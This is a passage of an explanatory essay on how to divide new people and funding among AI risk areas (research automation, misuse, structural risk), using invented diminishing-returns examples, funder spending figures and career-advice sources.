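Suppose that one more person working on research automation does 10 units of good if research is about to run away and 1 unit if it isn't, while one more person working on resilience does 4 units either way. Research automation is then the better choice only if the chance of a runaway is above one in three. If a runaway would double the value of resilience work, as the example of the two defence teams suggests it could, the threshold rises to 60 percent. Two people who agree on how many people work on each problem can therefore choose differently because they disagree about how likely a runaway is.

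Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because they think nobody has good grounds for putting a probability on catastrophe from AI. They prefer policies that help whichever view is right, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and defences against known dangers. Securing model weights would probably qualify too, but they would not want to rely on it alone, since they think society should prepare for shocks such as leaked weights.

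## How would one divide the next hundred people?

Suppose a hundred people are about to join AI safety and someone can decide which risk each of them works on. The usual rule is to put people on the most valuable problem until diminishing returns make the next person more useful on the second-best problem, then to start on the second, and so on. This rule appears in 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination among people with shared aims.

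If returns are logarithmic, the good the next person does equals a problem's weight (its importance times its tractability) divided by the number of people already working on it. Each newcomer therefore goes to the problem where that ratio is highest.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Problem | Weight | People now | Weight ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation | 3 | 200 | 0.015 |
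| Misuse | 2 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Structural risk | 1 | 40 | 0.025 |

The first 27 newcomers go to structural risk, although it has the lowest weight. By then 67 people work on it, and its ratio has fallen to that of research automation. The other 73 newcomers split three to one between research automation and structural risk, which keeps the two ratios equal. Research automation ends up with 55 of the hundred, structural risk with 45 and misuse with none. Misuse would get its first newcomer only after about 1,760 people had joined the other two.

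The exact split between the two fields hardly matters. Sending 50 people to each would do almost exactly as much good as the best split, and sending all 100 to research automation would do 82 percent as much. But sending all 100 to misuse would do only about an eighth as much.

### Which disagreements change the answer?

Two changes to the assumptions give very different divisions:

| Assumption | Research automation | Misuse | Structural risk |
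|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 55 | 0 | 45 |
| Only a tenth of the misuse effort is relevant | 20 | 47 | 33 |
| Research automation has a weight of 9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The second row reflects the dispute over how much misuse work bears on catastrophe. If only a tenth of it does, the 1,000 people count as 100. The ratio for misuse then rises to 0.02, above research automation's, and misuse gets the largest share of the newcomers.

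However, anyone who leaves fraud investigators out of the headcount must also leave the harm from fraud out of the weight. If that cuts the weight to a tenth too, the ratio returns to 0.002 and none of the next hundred people go to misuse.

If only a tenth of the misuse effort is relevant, a funder who keeps to the original division loses 11 percent of the good the hundred people could have done. If all of it is relevant, a funder who uses the second row loses about a third. A funder who thinks these two cases equally likely should therefore still send nobody to misuse. But at those odds, it would be worth assigning up to six of the hundred people solely to find out which case is true, if they could do so before the others started. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a very rough rule, that a community should spend 5 to 30 percent of its resources on gaining information.

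The third row represents a disagreement about the danger itself. Someone might choose a weight of 9 because they think that runaway research is likely, that it would be far worse than the other dangers, or that newcomers could do a lot about it. Even after 100 people have joined, the ratio for research automation is 0.03, still higher than the ratio for structural risk. Any weight above 7.5 gives the same division.

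Someone who doubts that research will run away might instead choose a weight of 1, in which case all 100 people should go to structural risk. Counting most alignment and control researchers as working on research automation would have the same effect, unless the weight rose too. The weights also leave out the effects of one area on another, such as the extra time biosecurity would have if AI research slowed.

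### What if other funders move too?

The example assumes that everyone else stays where they are. 80,000 Hours calls this "single-player" thinking and warns that it misleads people whose colleagues respond to what they do.

Suppose a donor pays for ten people to work on structural risk, and a second funder had planned to pay for the same ten. Those people would have done the work anyway, so the donation's effect is whatever the second funder does with the money it saves. If the second funder follows the same rule, it might hire ten people for research automation, and almost nothing is lost because the ratios for the two areas are equal. If it hires ten people for misuse, the donation does about a sixth as much good as it seemed to.

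80,000 Hours puts the general point as a sum:

value of taking an opportunity = its full value − the part that would have happened anyway + the value of what others do instead

People often forget the last term. They turn down a job because somebody equally good would take it, without asking what that person would otherwise do. If the other candidate would move to a neglected problem, taking the job can be worthwhile even though someone else would certainly have filled it.

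Displacement also gives donors a reason to wait, since someone else may pay first. If they all wait, a charity's leaders spend their time on fundraising and can't plan. 80,000 Hours suggests two ways to avoid this: interested donors can each cover a share of the funding gap in proportion to what they give in a year, or a donor can fund anything clearly good enough as soon as they find it, without comparing it with every other option.

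An unfilled funding gap is weak evidence that the biggest funders have overlooked something. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, one commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million and asked why they were still short. A Coefficient Giving staff member suggested that an organisation might want money from other donors, the extra work might be less useful than other grants, or nobody might have had time to look at the request. A small donor can add something in the first and last cases, but in the second should find out why the larger funder declined.

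### A few large funders

The division of people in AI safety depends heavily on a few funders' judgement. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay, calls the field a monopsony (a market with a single dominant buyer) and names Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy as its dominant funders. If one funder decides how to divide all hundred people and misjudges how much misuse work is relevant, that mistake affects the whole division. Ten funders judging independently would probably make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out.

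Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the clearest public account of how the largest of these funders has divided its money:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

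In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was more than twice what Coefficient Giving granted for biosecurity in 2025.

But biosecurity grew too, and in 2025 both programmes slightly more than doubled. A funder whose ratios were already equal would do the same, because under the rule it would then expand every field in proportion. These figures can't show how Coefficient Giving weights the two problems, since its AI grants cover much more than research automation and its biosecurity grants cover more than misuse of AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity*, which closed in May 2026, did list viruses engineered with AI tools among the threats to address, so the funder evidently did not think that governments and companies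 were already doing enough about this threat.

More donors do not necessarily bring more independent judgement. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, its main source of funds, more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million. The field therefore depends less on one fortune, but Coefficient Giving still advises where the money goes. *We need unhobbled donors* criticises pooled funds in general for the same reason, and urges individuals to give directly and quickly to new projects that large funders could expand later.

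The essay also points out that some donors can fund work that others can't. METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation without damaging its independence, and American charities can spend only a limited part of tax-deductible donations on lobbying. A small donor who can pay for such work may therefore do more good than one would expect from the size of the gift. The essay's writer works on communications, policy and field-building, which are among the areas it recommends funding, but the legal limits exist regardless.

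A large new source of money would also make the field dependent on AI companies' share prices. In TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that fortunes made in AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Only part of it would go to AI safety, and the projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. TNW observes that if those shares fall, so will the money for checking the companies' work. A funder planning a five-year programme on research automation should want some of the money to come from sources that don't depend on the success of companies automating their own research.

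### Can the same people do either job?

The arithmetic assumes that any of the hundred people could work equally well in either area, but a virologist may need years to become a useful machine-learning researcher, and most machine-learning researchers have never run a laboratory.

At the starting ratios, an average newcomer does 7.5 times as much good on research automation as on misuse. A biosecurity specialist should therefore keep working on misuse if they would be more than 7.5 times as productive there as on research automation. That is a large advantage, but someone with ten years' experience in one field and none in the other could have it. If only a tenth of the misuse effort is relevant, the specialist should stay unless they would be at least a third more productive on research automation.

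Greg Lewis, whose estimate of relevant biosecurity spending appeared earlier, faced a choice of this kind. He had trained as a doctor and decided to work on biological risks partly because of that background. 80,000 Hours uses him as an example of comparative advantage, which depends on how people's abilities compare across several jobs. Suppose there is one opening on research automation and one on misuse:

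| Candidate | Good done on research automation | Good done on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 9 | 6 |
| Biologist | 2 | 5 |

The engineer is better at both jobs. But if the engineer takes the job on research automation and the biologist takes the one on misuse, together they do 14 units of good, compared with 8 if they swap jobs. Few people can compare themselves with every other candidate like this. As a shortcut, *Comparative advantage in the talent market* suggests asking which abilities the field is short of and whether you have one of them.

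Some skills transfer more easily than others. In a May 2026 podcast with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Benjamin Todd said work on power concentration needs people who understand society and geopolitics, while preventing pandemics mainly takes engineering and company-building. He also thought people without an AI background could move into communications, operations or policy jobs within a couple of months. Someone who has managed an office or a payroll could therefore work on any of the three problems, and should give the ratios more weight than a virologist would.

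### What if everyone takes the same advice?

If each of the hundred people chooses the area with the highest starting ratio, they all join structural risk, which then has 140 people. The last to join does less than half as much good as they would have done on research automation, and the hundred together do about 15 percent less good than if they had split 55 to 45.

They could avoid this without consulting each other. If each person chose at random, with a 55 percent chance of research automation and a 45 percent chance of structural risk, the result would usually be within ten people of the best division. A division that is off by ten people would lose less than 1 percent of the benefit. Real newcomers can do better than chance by choosing according to their skills and job offers, as long as these don't lead everyone to the same area.

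A small field may also be unable to take so many people at once. If ten of the forty people on structural risk can each supervise three newcomers, the field can take only 30. Sending the other 15 to research automation would reduce the benefit by less than 2 percent, whereas leaving them without supervision might waste all their work.

Using old headcounts also causes overshoot. Most of the available estimates of the field's size predate Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety work. If another 100 people had already joined research automation in the example, the best division of the next hundred would change from 55 for research automation and 45 for misuse to 30 and 70.

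Funding for AI safety could grow faster than the field can use it. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models what could happen if large fortunes from Anthropic and OpenAI became available in 2028. The available money would be 31 times its 2025 level, but the field could at first use only 4.2 times that level well, or $920 million a year. It could not absorb the full amount until 2033.

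Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and its starting point looks low. It assumes that AI safety received $220 million in 2025, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year, possibly under a broader definition. By 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than the whole field could use well in 2028 under Chuzeville's model. Either the field can absorb money faster than Chuzeville assumes, or some of these grants are premature.

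### What did career advisers recommend?

80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). It admitted that this would leave other problems more neglected, because it would do little or no new research on careers outside AI. It suggested that someone else start a careers service for biosecurity and nuclear security, and published its plans partly so that others could adjust theirs.

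Announcing a move helps the field divide its effort only if somebody fills the gap. One reader replied that newer and smaller projects could not soon replace 80,000 Hours, an adviser with thirteen years of experience and a large audience. But 80,000 Hours was not abandoning misuse for research automation, since it kept biological threats that AI makes worse within its scope. It also still said that not everyone should work on AI.

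80,000 Hours gives individuals a similar answer in its 2026 career guide, advising them to take an excellent opportunity on a slightly less pressing problem over a mediocre one on the most pressing. It thinks a great economist should look for ways to apply economics to these problems instead of retraining as a biologist. It also warns against ruling out a dramatic career change too quickly, because it has seen many people make one successfully.

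For a whole community, *Doing good together* suggests a much wider spread than the invented example does. Even if everyone agreed about priorities, it would put roughly 40 percent of people on the top problem and 23 percent on the next one or two. Another 15 percent would go to neglected problems that might later reach the top, 12 percent to research on priorities, and 10 percent to work with a high chance of success. 80,000 Hours says that any of these figures could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more. They cover all the world's problems, so they can't determine how to divide people among risks from AI. But they allow for mistakes, so a funder who followed them would keep some people on misuse even if its best estimate was that none should work on it.

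### What should a newcomer or a funder find out first?

One newcomer barely changes the ratios. Joining the forty people on structural risk, for example, lowers that ratio only from 0.025 to 0.0244. The newcomer can therefore take the present ratios as given and think mostly about their own position. They should first find out which jobs they could get, who would take each one otherwise, and what that person would do instead. A hiring manager can often say in a short conversation who else would take the job. The newcomer should also ask whether many people with similar skills are about to make the same move.

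Funding a hundred people changes the ratios a great deal, and in the example it cuts the ratio for structural risk by more than half. The funder therefore needs to know how quickly returns fall and how many people each field can supervise, and it should ask other funders about their plans before it commits. Berger says that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, which planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, compare notes. The funder should also investigate how much of the existing misuse effort is relevant, because that could change where 47 of the hundred people go. It could hire twenty people at a time and recheck the headcounts before each new round.

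Checking takes staff time, however, and large funders are short of it. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving said its biggest bottleneck was people, not funding. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker on its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. At $200,000 a person, that would pay for 150 people for a year. Coefficient Giving was recruiting when it made these claims, and some of the money would have been granted without the new hire. But if the claims are roughly right, one or two of the next hundred people could do the most good by helping to decide where the others go.
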